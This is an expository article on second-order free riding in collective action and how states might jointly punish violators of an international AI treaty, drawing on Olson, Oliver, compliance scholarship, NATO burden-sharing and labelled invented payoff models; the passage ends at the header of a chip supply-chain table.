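# Second-order free riding and the joint punishment of states that break an AI treaty

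## What second-order free riding is

Second-order free riding means benefiting from the punishment of rule-breakers while leaving the burden of punishing them to others. A first-order free rider enjoys what a group produces, or the order that a rule brings, without contributing or keeping the rule. A second-order free rider may keep the rule but leaves enforcement to others. The problem belongs to the theory of collective action, which concerns why groups so often fail to do what all their members want. It is especially difficult for states because they have no government above them to punish violators. An agreement to halt dangerous AI projects would raise the problem because stopping such a project benefits every state, including those that did nothing to stop it. The states that act lose trade and face retaliation from the state that broke the agreement.

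### Public goods and free riding

Economists call a benefit a public good when a group cannot withhold it from members who did not pay for it. National defence and clean air are standard examples. In *Public Goods and Institutions*, a lecture on international relations, Slantchev (2005) works through a case with two states. Clean Great Lakes are worth $2 billion each to the United States and Canada, limiting pollution costs a country $1 billion, and one country's effort is enough to keep the water tolerably clean. If both clean up, each comes out $1 billion ahead. If only one does, the polluter gets the full $2 billion benefit without paying anything. The neighbour gets the same benefit, but it pays $1 billion and loses $2 billion in trade to the polluter's cheaper factories, so it ends up $1 billion worse off than if neither had cleaned up. Each country therefore does better by polluting,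 whatever the other does, and the lakes stay dirty although both would prefer them clean. Game theorists call this structure the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The economist Mancur Olson applied the same reasoning to groups of every kind. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson 1965) argues that reaching any common goal provides a public good, because every member of the group benefits. A self-interested member therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. *The Free Rider Problem*, Cullity's encyclopedia entry on the philosophy of free riding, gives the conditions under which this temptation arises: what a member receives depends mainly on the contributions of others, it loses more by contributing than it gains from its own contribution, and its choice has little influence on anyone else's. The size of the group also matters. Cullity quotes David Hume's remark of 1739–40 that two neighbours can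 agree to drain a meadow, since each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, whereas a thousand people cannot, since each will look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

Olson exempted two kinds of group from his claim that people will not act in their common interest: those that are quite small, and those in which coercion or "some other special device" makes members do so. Readers have often taken him to mean that nobody ever contributes, and according to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, his argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". That name is too strong, given his exceptions. Olson called the special device a selective incentive, meaning a reward that goes only to those who contribute or a penalty that falls only on those who do not. Strikers use a selective incentive when they threaten to ostracise a strike-breaker,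 and so does a group of states that cuts off trade with a member that has broken a treaty.

### Why punishment is a public good too

Olson explained how a selective incentive affects the person who receives it, but not why anyone would use their own resources to supply one. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer argued in 1970 that if it is always irrational to contribute to a common goal, it must also be irrational to contribute to the penalties that make others contribute, and in that case selective incentives explain nothing.

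The sociologist Pamela Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, accepted the first half of this and rejected the second. To punish a free rider, she wrote, "provides a public good". If the punishment works and the free rider comes back into line, every member enjoys the result, including those who spent nothing on it, so each would rather that another member did the punishing. She put the choice into a formula. Let G(k) be what a member gains when k others cooperate. Let p(k) be the probability that exactly k of them cooperate if the member does not use the incentive, p′(k) the same probability if it does, and U the cost of using it. Leaving aside what other punishers might do, using the incentive is rational when

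Σ G(k)·p′(k) − Σ G(k)·p(k) > U.

The left side of the condition includes only the punisher's own gain. The second-order problem is that the condition leaves out what the rest of the group gains.

But the condition can hold, because punishing and contributing place different burdens on a member and have different effects. Oliver therefore thought that Frohlich and Oppenheimer had gone too far. A member for whom contributing alone makes no sense may still find it worthwhile to make others contribute. Punishment also has an advantage over reward as an incentive, because a reward must go to everyone who cooperates, while a penalty goes only to those who do not. The more people a reward persuades, the more the rewarder must provide, but if everyone complies under threat of a penalty, the punisher only has to make the threat. Oliver noted two complications. People who are punished may retaliate,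 which makes punishing harder on the punisher. And as long as enough members keep the rule anyway, a punisher gains little by pursuing occasional breaches, so enforcement lapses until breaches become common enough to make it worthwhile again. Oliver found this cycle in law enforcement and in the immunisation of schoolchildren.

In 1986 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi gave the two levels of cooperation separate names. Elementary cooperation is contributing to the good itself, and instrumental cooperation is contributing to a system that sanctions those who do not. He argued that members of a large group cannot hold one another to elementary cooperation by mutual control, so they cooperate instrumentally to set up a sanctioning system, and he supported this idea with experiments. This describes well enough how towns come to have police, but the free-rider problem remains because the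 system also needs contributions. Hilbe (2014) notes that courts and police forces are costly to maintain, and that people can exploit them just as they exploit the good these institutions protect. For example, a citizen who never steals but never pays the taxes that fund courts and police is a first-order cooperator and a second-order free rider.

Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, studied systems of collective sanctions and found second-order cooperation surprisingly robust relative to first-order cooperation. A hypocrite, who breaks the rule but presses others to keep it, free-rides at the first level while cooperating at the second. Heckathorn suggests that hypocrites can help a group start acting together and continue when conditions worsen. By this reasoning, a government with a poor record of its own might still be willing to enforce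 the rules against others. Second-order cooperation can still fail, however, because the finding is only that it is more robust than first-order cooperation.

The second level, punishment, seems burdensome for states. Slantchev observes that economic sanctions harm the states that impose them as well as their target, and he thinks this is why states so often implement them badly. When several states have to punish together, each must also check that the others are not quietly avoiding their share of the burden. He sees the same problem in collective security, the promise that all members will respond to an attack on any one of them, because every member benefits from victory but has a reason to leave the burden to others. Lawyers have also taken up the idea. *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* is an article about what stands in the way of effective sanctions when a state does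 not comply with an environmental agreement.

### Three ways to fail a treaty

A state can fail to support a treaty in three ways that are easily confused. It can refuse to join. It can join and then break the rule, which makes it a violator. Or it can join and keep the rule but do less than its share, or nothing, to punish a violator, which makes it a shirker. A member that penalises the violator at some loss to itself is a punisher. In a strike, the worker who never joined the union is like the state that refuses to join, and the member who crosses the picket line is the violator. The member who stays out on strike but still drinks with the one who crossed is the shirker, and the member who refuses to drink with that person is the punisher.

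The outsider and the violator take advantage of other states' restraint, while the shirker takes advantage of their spending on punishment. Cullity distinguishes public goods that need people to hold back from doing something, as with pollution limits, from those that need people to give up resources, as when volunteers join an army. A treaty that forbids a kind of weapon or research is the first sort of good, and punishing those who ignore it is the second. A state can do well at one and contribute nothing to the other. Shirking is the hardest of the three failures to establish, because a shirker has not broken the treaty unless it contains a duty to punish.

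If the members add a strict duty to join in every punishment and can enforce it, fewer of them will shirk. But a government that foresees what it would lose by punishing its own trading partners may then decide not to sign, and a treaty with few members and no shirkers may be worse than one with many members and many shirkers.

### An invented example

An invented example shows the incentives. Five treaty members, A to E, face another state that has broken the treaty. They value stopping it at 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 units respectively, or 100 in total. Any member may punish the violator, but loses 6 units by doing so. Each member that punishes raises the probability that the violator stops by 0.2, from 0 if none punish to 1 if all five do.

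One more punisher is therefore worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 to the group and costs 6. But the state that punishes receives only its own share of the 20, which is 0.2 × 40 = 8 for A, 4 each for B and C, and 2 each for D and E. Only A gains more than the 6 it spends, so only A punishes. The table gives each state's expected gain after costs in three situations.

| Member | Value of stopping the violator | Its gain from one more punisher | Net gain if only A punishes | Net gain if all five punish | Net gain if it alone shirks |
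|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 8 | 2 | 34 | 32 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| E | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Group | 100 | 20 | 14 | 70 | |

If only A punishes, the group is 14 better off than if nobody does. If all five punished, it would be 70 better off, and every member would do better than when A punishes alone. Even D and E would go from 2 to 4. But the five won't all punish if each pursues only its own interest, because D can go from 4 to 8 by stopping while the others continue.

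The second row of the table shows that when A acts alone, B ends up with twice A's net gain despite caring half as much about stopping the violator, because A bears the burden of punishing and B does not. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) calls this kind of outcome the "exploitation of the great by the small". *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (Heckathorn 1996) notes that the incentive to defect disappears when the good is valuable enough, and Olson calls a group privileged if at least one member is in that position. The other states still benefit from A's presence, because without A nobody would punish, although all four remaining states would gain if all four did. The group would then have a second-order free rider problem but no second-order free riding, since there would be no punishment to benefit from.

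The arithmetic depends on some simplifications. Every punisher adds the same 0.2, however many others have joined, so no state needs to guess what the rest will do. Olson made similar assumptions, which Oliver lists as restrictive. Later writers who dropped them found that collective action was sometimes rational and sometimes not. If sanctions had no effect until three states took part, for instance, B's decision would depend on what it expected the others to do. The example also has only one breach and one response, so nobody can later reward or resent what a state did.

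### Who punishes the shirkers?

An obvious remedy is to punish B, C, D and E for shirking. Punishing the violator leaves B and C each 2 worse off than shirking does, and D and E each 4 worse off, so the threat of a small penalty, slightly larger than those losses, would get them to take part. *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, a paper on second-order rewards, describes the general proposal, which is to sanction those who fail to sanction and to support lower-order sanctions with higher-order ones.

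But penalizing shirkers also has a cost, and every member gains from an extra punisher whether or not it helped to recruit that state. This creates a third-order free rider, a state that punishes violators but leaves it to others to punish shirkers. Penalizing that state creates a fourth-order problem, and so on without end. Using the same invented figures, suppose a state can get one shirker to join the punishment by spending a further 6 on pressure. The extra punisher is worth 8 to A and at most 4 to any other state, so A will apply the pressure and the others will leave it to A, as they did when the task was punishing the violator.

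The regress is a good reason to doubt that adding levels helps by itself, but it does not prove that every level must fail. It stops wherever some member's own gain covers the cost of acting, and costs need not be the same at each level. If pressure on a shirker cost 3 instead of 6, B and C would have reason to apply it too. Oliver gives the workplace fund-raising campaign as an example of a chain that works. The organisers give business leaders a line of thanks in a newspaper advertisement and a lunch, which costs little compared with the contributions it brings in. The leaders then use their control over promotions and working conditions to get those contributions from their employees.

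States have seldom found the second link so easy. For years during the Cold War, the United States pressed its NATO allies to carry more of the alliance's burden, by Slantchev's account without success. It threatened to withhold its protection, but the allies did not find the threat credible and kept paying less than their share.

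## Deciding whether a treaty needs punishment

If states kept their treaties without any threat of punishment, nobody would have to punish violators and second-order free riding would hardly matter. Some scholars of international law think this is close to the truth. Political scientists call them the managerial school because they see a breach as a problem for the parties to solve together, and only rarely as an offence.

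### The case for managing breaches

In *On Compliance*, the lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) begin by conceding that nobody can measure how often states comply in general. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The claims that states usually comply and that they cheat whenever it benefits them are therefore both starting assumptions rather than findings. Chayes and Chayes adopt the first because they want to improve compliance, and they think the second draws attention away from most of what keeps treaties working.

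Chayes and Chayes also think it the more plausible of the two. Government time is scarce, so a ministry follows an existing rule instead of repeatedly recalculating whether compliance still serves its interests. An official who proposes an open breach has a hard case to make. States are also free to refuse a treaty, and the ones they sign usually come out of years of bargaining within and between governments, so the text already suits their interests to some degree. Officials also feel bound by law and react strongly when others break it. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted Soviet and American missile defences. Without the treaty, the United States would have answered a Soviet defence system with one of its own or another military move. The same system, built in breach of the treaty, would have provoked widespread hostility and damaged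 relations for a long time.

On the managerial view, most breaches have innocent causes. The treaty's wording may be ambiguous, the government may lack the means to carry it out, or economic and social conditions may change in ways the government cannot control. A penalty does not help a ministry that cannot afford inspectors. The remedies are better procedures for settling disputes, money and technical help, and more openness about what each party is doing. Openness also deters breaches, because a state expects to gain less from a breach if it thinks others will discover it, even if no sanction follows.

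Sanctions look poor by comparison because they are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and retaliation over a technical lapse can start a long cycle of reprisals. The difficulty states have in sharing the burden of punishment is, if anything, another argument for the managerial view. Chayes and Chayes accept that governments sometimes break treaties deliberately, but they suspect that where violations are endemic, the original bargain was bad. They ask only for an "acceptable" level of compliance, judged by what the treaty is meant to protect.

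### Why good compliance may mean little

The best-known reply accepts that compliance is high but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts. Orchestras in her district have lost three quarters of their rehearsals but make no more mistakes than those in a rival district, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that an orchestra with less rehearsal time will choose easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to keep breaking.

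Judging a treaty's compliance record requires a measure of how hard the treaty is to comply with. Downs and colleagues propose depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty can have a perfect compliance record and achieve nothing. Chayes and Chayes themselves describe such a case, in which members of the international whaling convention fully respected its quotas but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

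A model of two trading states shows why deep treaties need punishment. Without a treaty, each state sets a tariff of 100 per cent. With a treaty, each is tempted to cheat for one period, and if it does, the other suspends the treaty for a fixed time. The states discount the future slightly, valuing a gain next period at 95 per cent of the same gain today. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if cheating brings two periods of suspension. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. Under the payoffs assumed, even permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. In general, the violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the breach, whether or not the result seems fair.

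The historical evidence mostly fits the view that more demanding treaties need stronger enforcement. The American–Soviet SALT agreements of the 1970s had little enforcement, but they also required little. SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. States made most of their cuts in ozone-depleting gases before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them. Trade rules did become more demanding, and their enforcement became stronger as well. Either party to a dispute could block a ruling under the old world trade rules, but a World Trade Organization ruling takes effect unless all members agree to reject it. Some breaches were also not innocent. After the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 per cent larger than announced, which is hard to blame on vague wording or a shortage of funds.

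Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit or more. The regime then required tankers to install separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Managerial writers credit better design and openness, since an inspector can see a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Probably both mattered. Ports used inspections to decide which ships to detain, and owners cared about passing because detention was expensive.

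Some deep treaties don't fit the enforcement school's argument. The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, reduced conventional forces in Europe and cut strategic warheads by 40 per cent made no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the collapse of the Soviet system makes it impossible to say what states would otherwise have done. This is less convincing for the missile treaty, which the two sides signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union ended. They also grant that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Their argument removes the main reason to be confident that a deep treaty would succeed without punishment, because the good compliance record comes largely from treaties that required less, but it doesn't prove that every such treaty would fail.

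### What treaties leave unwritten

Koremenos (2013), in *What's left out and why?*, examined a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations and found that 77 of them, or 33 per cent, formally provide for punishment. The share is 46 per cent for economic agreements and 44 per cent for human rights agreements, but only 17 per cent for security agreements and 9 per cent for environmental ones. Her definition of punishment is broad, since it includes agreements that only let a member complain to the UN Security Council.

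She then tested whether agreements provide for punishment where theory predicts they should. One set of coders judged what problem each agreement had to solve, and a separate set recorded its provisions. Agreements whose members had strong incentives to cheat were on average 29 percentage points more likely to provide for punishment. The difference was 43 points where governments had trouble binding themselves or their successors. Agreements between only two states were less likely to provide for it. The resulting model classified 85 per cent of the sample correctly. States seem to add punishment when they have a reason to, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it plays almost no part.

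Thirteen agreements had no written provision for punishment, although the model predicted at least an even chance that each would have one. They include the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and a convention against the financing of terrorism. Koremenos suspects that in many such cases the members understood that they might punish a breach but chose not to write this down. There is good evidence of this for the terrorism convention. *What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos 2012), a conference draft, notes that the Security Council later adopted a resolution that in effect enforces the convention, even though the convention never mentions the Council. In the published article, she reports some form of enforcement for five of the thirteen agreements and one clear failure.

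Koremenos's leading example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, is not among the thirteen. It forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons and contains no formal punishment provision. She argues that punishment is not superfluous here, because a state could gain a great deal by misusing nuclear technology and the consequences could be devastating, and that nothing else in the treaty serves the same purpose. Yet cheating has not become widespread, so she concludes that members expect others to notice a breach and perhaps act on it. Leaving the response unspecified lets members fit it to the case, and it suits powerful states that want discretion. The misclassified agreements do tend to have members with more varied political regimes and more unequal armed forces, although her comparison of regimes covers only seven of them.

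This reading is plausible but hard to refute. Koremenos suggests that a failure to find informal punishment may itself be a sign that the threat worked, but we would also find none if there had never been a threat. A treaty's silence on punishment may also mean that the negotiators couldn't agree on a penalty. Dai (2002) notes in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* that information about breaches matters even without formal enforcement, because punishment sometimes rests on tacit expectations. But even a real understanding has a weakness when several states must act, because knowing who broke the treaty doesn't settle who should respond.

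### Paying states to comply

A treaty could instead reward states that keep it. In principle, a reward larger than the gain from cheating should work as well as a penalty of the same size, and it leaves no state worse off than before. Yet only one of the 234 agreements, the convention banning biological weapons, contains a formal reward, and it provides for punishment too. Koremenos found six that offer help to members that might struggle to comply, and three of those also provide for punishment. She calls this surprisingly few if the managerial school is right about the value of assistance, though states may arrange help outside the treaty.

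A state may already have spent a payment for signing by the time it is tempted to cheat, but a yearly payment for compliance can still be withheld. Once a state expects the yearly payment, stopping it amounts to a penalty. This penalty is unusually convenient because the states that impose it save money.

The difficulty with paying a violator to stop is raising the money. Suppose five members value stopping the violator at 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 units, and the violator will stop for 30. State A, which values it at 40, would pay the whole sum and still gain 10, while the others would benefit without paying. If the violator asks for 50, the group would still gain 50 by paying, but no member values the result enough to pay alone. The reward is a public good, just as punishment is. Other states may also conclude that they can get paid by threatening a breach.

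The Montreal Protocol ran into this problem on a large scale. Its rich members agreed to compensate poorer ones for cutting their emissions. According to Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the payments mainly shifted the difficulty from getting rich states to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay poor states to cut theirs.

### When a harsher penalty keeps states out

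A state can avoid a treaty's penalties by never joining, so Barrett treats compliance and participation as separate problems. In his wider work, he studies which treaties can last when states are free to choose whether to join and comply. He faults the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for concentrating on targets and timetables and neglecting both problems.

A simple model of an AI agreement shows how the two problems pull against each other. Let V be what membership is worth to a developer, C the cost of following the rules, G the extra gain from secretly breaking them, H the cost of hiding the breach, and F the loss if a penalty falls. A cheat suffers the penalty with probability p. An honest member suffers it by mistake with probability q. Staying outside is worth 0, honest membership is worth V − C − qF, and cheating is worth V + G − H − pF. Following the rules beats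 cheating when

(p − q)F > G + C − H

and beats staying outside when

V − C − qF > 0.

The first condition sets a minimum penalty and the second a maximum. This example uses made-up values of V = 48, C = 20, G = 35, H = 10, p = 0.5 and q = 0.06, on a different scale from the five-state example. In this example, V rises in proportion to the share of the world's frontier AI capacity that the agreement covers. That share starts at 60 per cent.

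| Situation | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty honest members accept |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 102 | 467 |
| Cheats are punished half as often (p = 0.25) | 237 | 467 |
| Honest members are punished twice as often (q = 0.12) | 118 | 233 |
| Both of these changes | 346 | 233 |
| Coverage of 30 per cent instead of 60 | 102 | 67 |

In the last two rows no penalty works, because any penalty harsh enough to deter cheating would drive honest members away. Better detection, fewer mistakes and wider membership all widen the range of workable penalties, so a treaty that starts small has a narrower range. The model assumes that somebody imposes F. In practice, p depends on the members' willingness to punish as well as on inspection. If inspectors find 80 per cent of breaches and the members act on half of those found, p is 0.4. Second-order free riding lowers p and so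 raises the penalty that the treaty needs.

Treaty designers can respond by making it less attractive to stay out, for instance with trade measures against non-members, or by admitting only states that expect to comply. Downs and colleagues think the second approach may explain why many deep agreements have few members, but they say they do not know whether states must choose between depth and breadth. They also think penalties in trade agreements are mild partly because some leaders expect to want to break the rules themselves when a protected industry presses them, and so prefer penalties they could bear.

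### Testing a limit on AI training

Whether a treaty needs punishment depends largely on how large the gain from cheating is, how fast it arrives and whether others can undo it. The gain from a tariff builds up over time, and the state that raised the tariff can lower it again. So management may be enough for small breaches of that kind, with punishment kept in reserve for large ones.

An AI treaty might cap the computing power a developer may use to train a frontier model, meaning one at the limit of current capability. If the cap lies above anything developers plan to do, the treaty is shallow and will probably have an excellent compliance record. If the cap blocks training runs that developers want to carry out, the gain from cheating could be very large, since the violator would have a system its rivals had agreed not to build. States with no frontier developers would be less tempted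 to cheat, because they give up little by signing. A high compliance rate across all members would therefore be almost no evidence that the few states that do have such developers were complying.

The gain from a violation would also come quickly. A large training run takes weeks or months, and the developer can use the model as soon as it is ready, when a coalition may still be arguing over the evidence. Reversing the gain would be harder still, because although inspectors can dismantle a data centre, a trained model is a set of files, and they could not easily establish that no copy survived.

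Because of this last point, any penalty that arrives late is a weaker deterrent. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that sanctions begin a year after the breach and reduce the violator's payoff by 10 units a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, permanent sanctions are equivalent to losing 190 units today, enough to deter a breach worth 35. If the violator expects the new system to make it strong enough to escape the sanctions after two years, the loss is only about 18.5 units, which is less than the breach is worth.

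Much of the managerial programme would still be useful. Members would disagree in good faith about whether further training of an existing model falls under the cap, or whether several smaller runs add up to one large one, and some governments would lack the staff to inspect their own data centres. Those cases call for clarification and help. But if a government lets a run above the cap continue after the other members have objected, the treaty needs a penalty that can start before the run ends, when stopping it would still deprive the violator of the model.

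## Working out which states would punish unasked

If a penalty has to begin within weeks, treaty members have little time to recruit one another. Much then depends on which states would punish a violator without being asked. Olson's theory of groups includes a test for identifying them.

### Olson's condition for a privileged group

Let V be what the whole group gains from some amount of a public good, C the total cost of that amount, and F the fraction of V that goes to one particular member. That member does well to pay for everything itself when F × V is greater than C, which is the same as

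F > C/V.

A group is privileged if at least one member meets this condition. In the invented example of five treaty members, one more punisher is worth 20 units to the group and costs 6, so C/V is 0.3. State A has 40 of the group's 100 units at stake, so its fraction is 0.4 and it passes. B and C have fractions of 0.2, D and E have 0.1, and all four fail. A's margin is fairly small, and it would stop punishing if the cost rose above 8 or if it valued stopping the violator at less than 30. B and C would start if the cost fell below 4.

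Olson claimed only a "presumption" that a privileged group gets its public good. Members who would each gain from supplying it alone might all hold back because each wrongly expects another to supply it, though he doubted that they would keep making this mistake. A privileged group may also get too little of the good. In the example, each of the five punishments brings the group a benefit of 20 at a cost of 6, so all five are worth supplying, but A supplies only one and nobody supplies the rest. Olson's remedy is for members to split every additional cost in proportion to their shares of the benefit. A would then bear 2.4 of the 6 units that each punishment costs, B and C 1.2 each, and D and E 0.6 each. Even D would then want all five punishments, although the side payments this requires are hard to arrange.

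If no member passes the test, the size of the group matters more. Olson called a group latent when it is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes, and he expected such a group to get nothing without selective incentives. An intermediate group is small enough for members to notice, and it may get the good, but only if its members coordinate, at least tacitly. Only a handful of states could seriously harm an AI developer abroad, so they would probably form a privileged or an intermediate group.

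### What NATO's defence budgets showed

Olson's prediction that small members exploit large ones was easiest to check on military alliances, because a force that deters a common enemy protects every ally. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that pay the same price for defence, though Big Atlantis values it more. Alone, each buys defence until one more unit is worth no more than it costs. Once they are allies, each is also protected by the other's forces, so it has more defence than it would pay for and cuts back. In the end, Big Atlantis buys as much as it did before the alliance and Little Atlantis buys nothing. The split is less extreme if a country spends part of what it saves on more defence, but the larger ally still pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit.

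Olson and Zeckhauser then ranked 14 of NATO's 15 members in 1964 by national income and by the percentage of it that each spent on defence. They left out Iceland, which has no armed forces. The United States, with the largest economy, spent 9.0 per cent, and Luxembourg, with the smallest of the 14, spent 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation was 0.49, on a scale where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was significant at the 5 per cent level and persisted when they allowed for income per head.

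Portugal fits the theory worst. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 and the second-highest defence burden, 7.7 per cent. Among the other 13, the correlation rises to about 0.73. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and Olson and Zeckhauser use this to argue more generally that a state does more for an alliance when its forces also serve a purpose of its own. The same should be true of punishment. If B's firms stood to gain 3 units from the violator's exclusion from their markets, B would gain 7 and lose 6 by punishing, so it would join A without persuasion.

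The test is rough, since it covers a single year and can't separate what the United States spent on NATO from what it spent on its interests elsewhere. Comparisons of defence burdens with national income also show little sign of the pattern after 1967, although it reappeared after 2002. Olson and Zeckhauser allow for one exception, all-out war or extreme insecurity, when a country may put everything it gains from its allies' efforts back into defence. Britain did not reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American strength grew. States might behave in the same way if they saw an AI project as a threat to their survival, but probably not if they saw it as one risk among many.

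Large states also find it hard to escape this position by bargaining. Suppose A says it will punish only if B does too. If B believes this, it should agree, because it gets 2 when both punish and 0 when neither does. But B has reason to doubt the threat, because it knows that A would still gain 2 by punishing alone. Olson and Zeckhauser found the same weakness in large allies, which helps to explain why American threats did not persuade the rest of NATO. The alliance's forces matter most to the large ally, and even a successful threat would add only the little that a small ally can contribute.

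### Whether a treaty needs a hegemon

Some scholars of international relations built a theory of world order on the idea of a privileged group. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the world economy needs one country to stabilise it. By his account, between 1929 and 1931 Britain could no longer do this and the United States would not, so every country protected its own interests and all of them suffered. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes the theory of hegemonic stability as the view that strong international rules develop more easily when power is concentrated in one dominant state, the hegemon. He connects this view with Olson's point that large actors have more reason to provide collective goods. If the theory is right, members of an AI treaty can count on punishment only while their strongest member is able and willing to carry it out.

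Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished two versions of the theory. Roughly, the hegemon provides the good for everyone in the benevolent version and makes the other states contribute in the coercive one. Both versions assume that the good is public and that the other states cannot act collectively, and Snidal thought the second assumption was probably false. In his models, the group may even be better off after the hegemon declines than it was at the height of the hegemon's power, and the gains may be shared more fairly.

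The invented example shows how other states might take over from A. Without A, neither B nor C will punish alone, since each would spend 6 to gain 4. But if each punishes on condition that the other does, each gains 8 for the 6 it spends, a net gain of 2. B and C are then a minimum coalition, the smallest set of states that gains from punishing even if nobody else joins. The probability that the violator stops is 0.4, twice what it was when A punished alone. B, C, D and E have a combined net gain of 12 in either case, but B and C now bear the burden instead of A.

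More generally, a state that values stopping the violator at v gains from taking part in a joint punishment by n states when

0.2 × n × v > 6.

A needs no partner to punish, B and C each need one, and D and E each need at least three. The bargain between B and C is also worth making while A is still punishing, and would raise the group's gain from 14 to 42. It requires B and C each to see whether the other is punishing and to stop if the other stops. Otherwise B gets 4 by leaving the punishment to C, compared with 2 by sharing it.

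Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but called his defence of this ill-founded and offered a different model. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that critics of hegemonic stability theory had overstated their case. Her subject was free trade, where each state's best policy depends on what the others do and states often lack information that others have. B and C would face both difficulties if neither could observe the other's trade with the violator. A minimum coalition can therefore replace a hegemon, but identifying one gives less reason to expect punishment than identifying a single state that would gain by punishing alone.

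### How the punishers' efforts combine

The arithmetic so far adds the punishments together. This is reasonable for a general cut in trade, where each closed market hurts the violator a little more, but not for withholding a component the violator depends on. If only one state makes the component, that state's refusal to sell is enough. If several states make it, all of them must refuse, because the violator can buy everything it needs from any state that still sells it. Economists call a good "best-shot" if one contributor is enough, and "weakest-link" if a single shirker ruins the result.

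The table shows what each case means for A and B, with the values and the cost of 6 unchanged.

| How efforts combine | A's net gain if it punishes alone | B's net gain if all five punish | B's net gain if it alone shirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| One punisher suffices | 34 | 14 | 20 |
| All five must punish | −6 | 14 | 0 |

When one punisher is enough, every member passes Olson's test, because even D would lose 6 and gain 10 by punishing alone. The states still have to settle who acts, since each would prefer that another did. If only B and C can act, and neither knows what the other will do, one stable outcome is for each to act with a probability of 0.7. That leaves a 9 per cent chance that neither acts and the violator carries on, although either would have gained by stopping it alone.

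When all five states must punish for the effort to work, no state gains by free riding. If all five take part, the net gains are the same as before, from 34 for A down to 4 for D and E, but a state that shirks now gets nothing because the effort fails without it. Punishing is also riskier, since a state that punishes while another holds back loses its 6 units and achieves nothing. If everyone expects one member to shirk, nobody will punish.

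Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, describe this kind of problem with Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Both outcomes are stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change, but all the hunters prefer the stag. Babic and Wong use the parable for relations between the United States and China over AI, and it applies equally well to a penalty that needs every member. The amount of trust each state needs depends on its stakes. A should take part if it sees more than a 15 per cent chance that the other four will all act, but D and E need more than 60 per cent. If the others decide independently, D has to be about 88 per cent sure that each one will act. The states that care least about the breach are therefore the most likely to make the penalty fail,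 and they may do so because they doubt their partners rather than because they want to free-ride.

Many real cases fall between these: punishment takes a minimum total effort, which some of the members can reach without the others. *Abiding by the Vote* (Schneider and Slantchev 2013) models an international action that succeeds only if the resources in its favour exceed the resources against it by a fixed amount. Suppose that three punishers would stop the violator for certain and two would achieve nothing. If A, B and C punish, each of them is decisive, and D and E can safely stay out. But if a friend of the violator spends enough to cancel the effect of two punishments, all five members have to punish.

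In an example from Schneider and Slantchev, the European Union's restrictions on genetically modified crops cut American sales of modified maize there from $211 million in 1997 to $0.5 million in 2005. The United States threatened to end aid to African countries that kept their own restrictions on importing modified crops, and the EU spent heavily on institutions in those countries to make up for the aid they might lose. A powerful violator of an AI treaty could put the same kind of pressure on members still deciding whether to punish it.

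### The chip supply chain, stage by stage

Advocates of an AI treaty sometimes argue that advanced chips make enforcement far easier because so few governments control them. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The team claims that a coalition that controls chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter, detect and, if necessary, disrupt forbidden projects in countries that never joined.

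An AI chip begins as a design, which a factory prints onto silicon. To make the transistors small enough, the factory needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data fast enough. Stopping any one of these steps stops the production of current chips, so one determined government may be enough if it controls every supplier at a step. Where a step has suppliers in several countries, all of their governments have to refuse. The table lists who controls each step, according to MIRI, and which governments would have to act.

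| Stage | Who holds it | Governments that must refuse | Can one government close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
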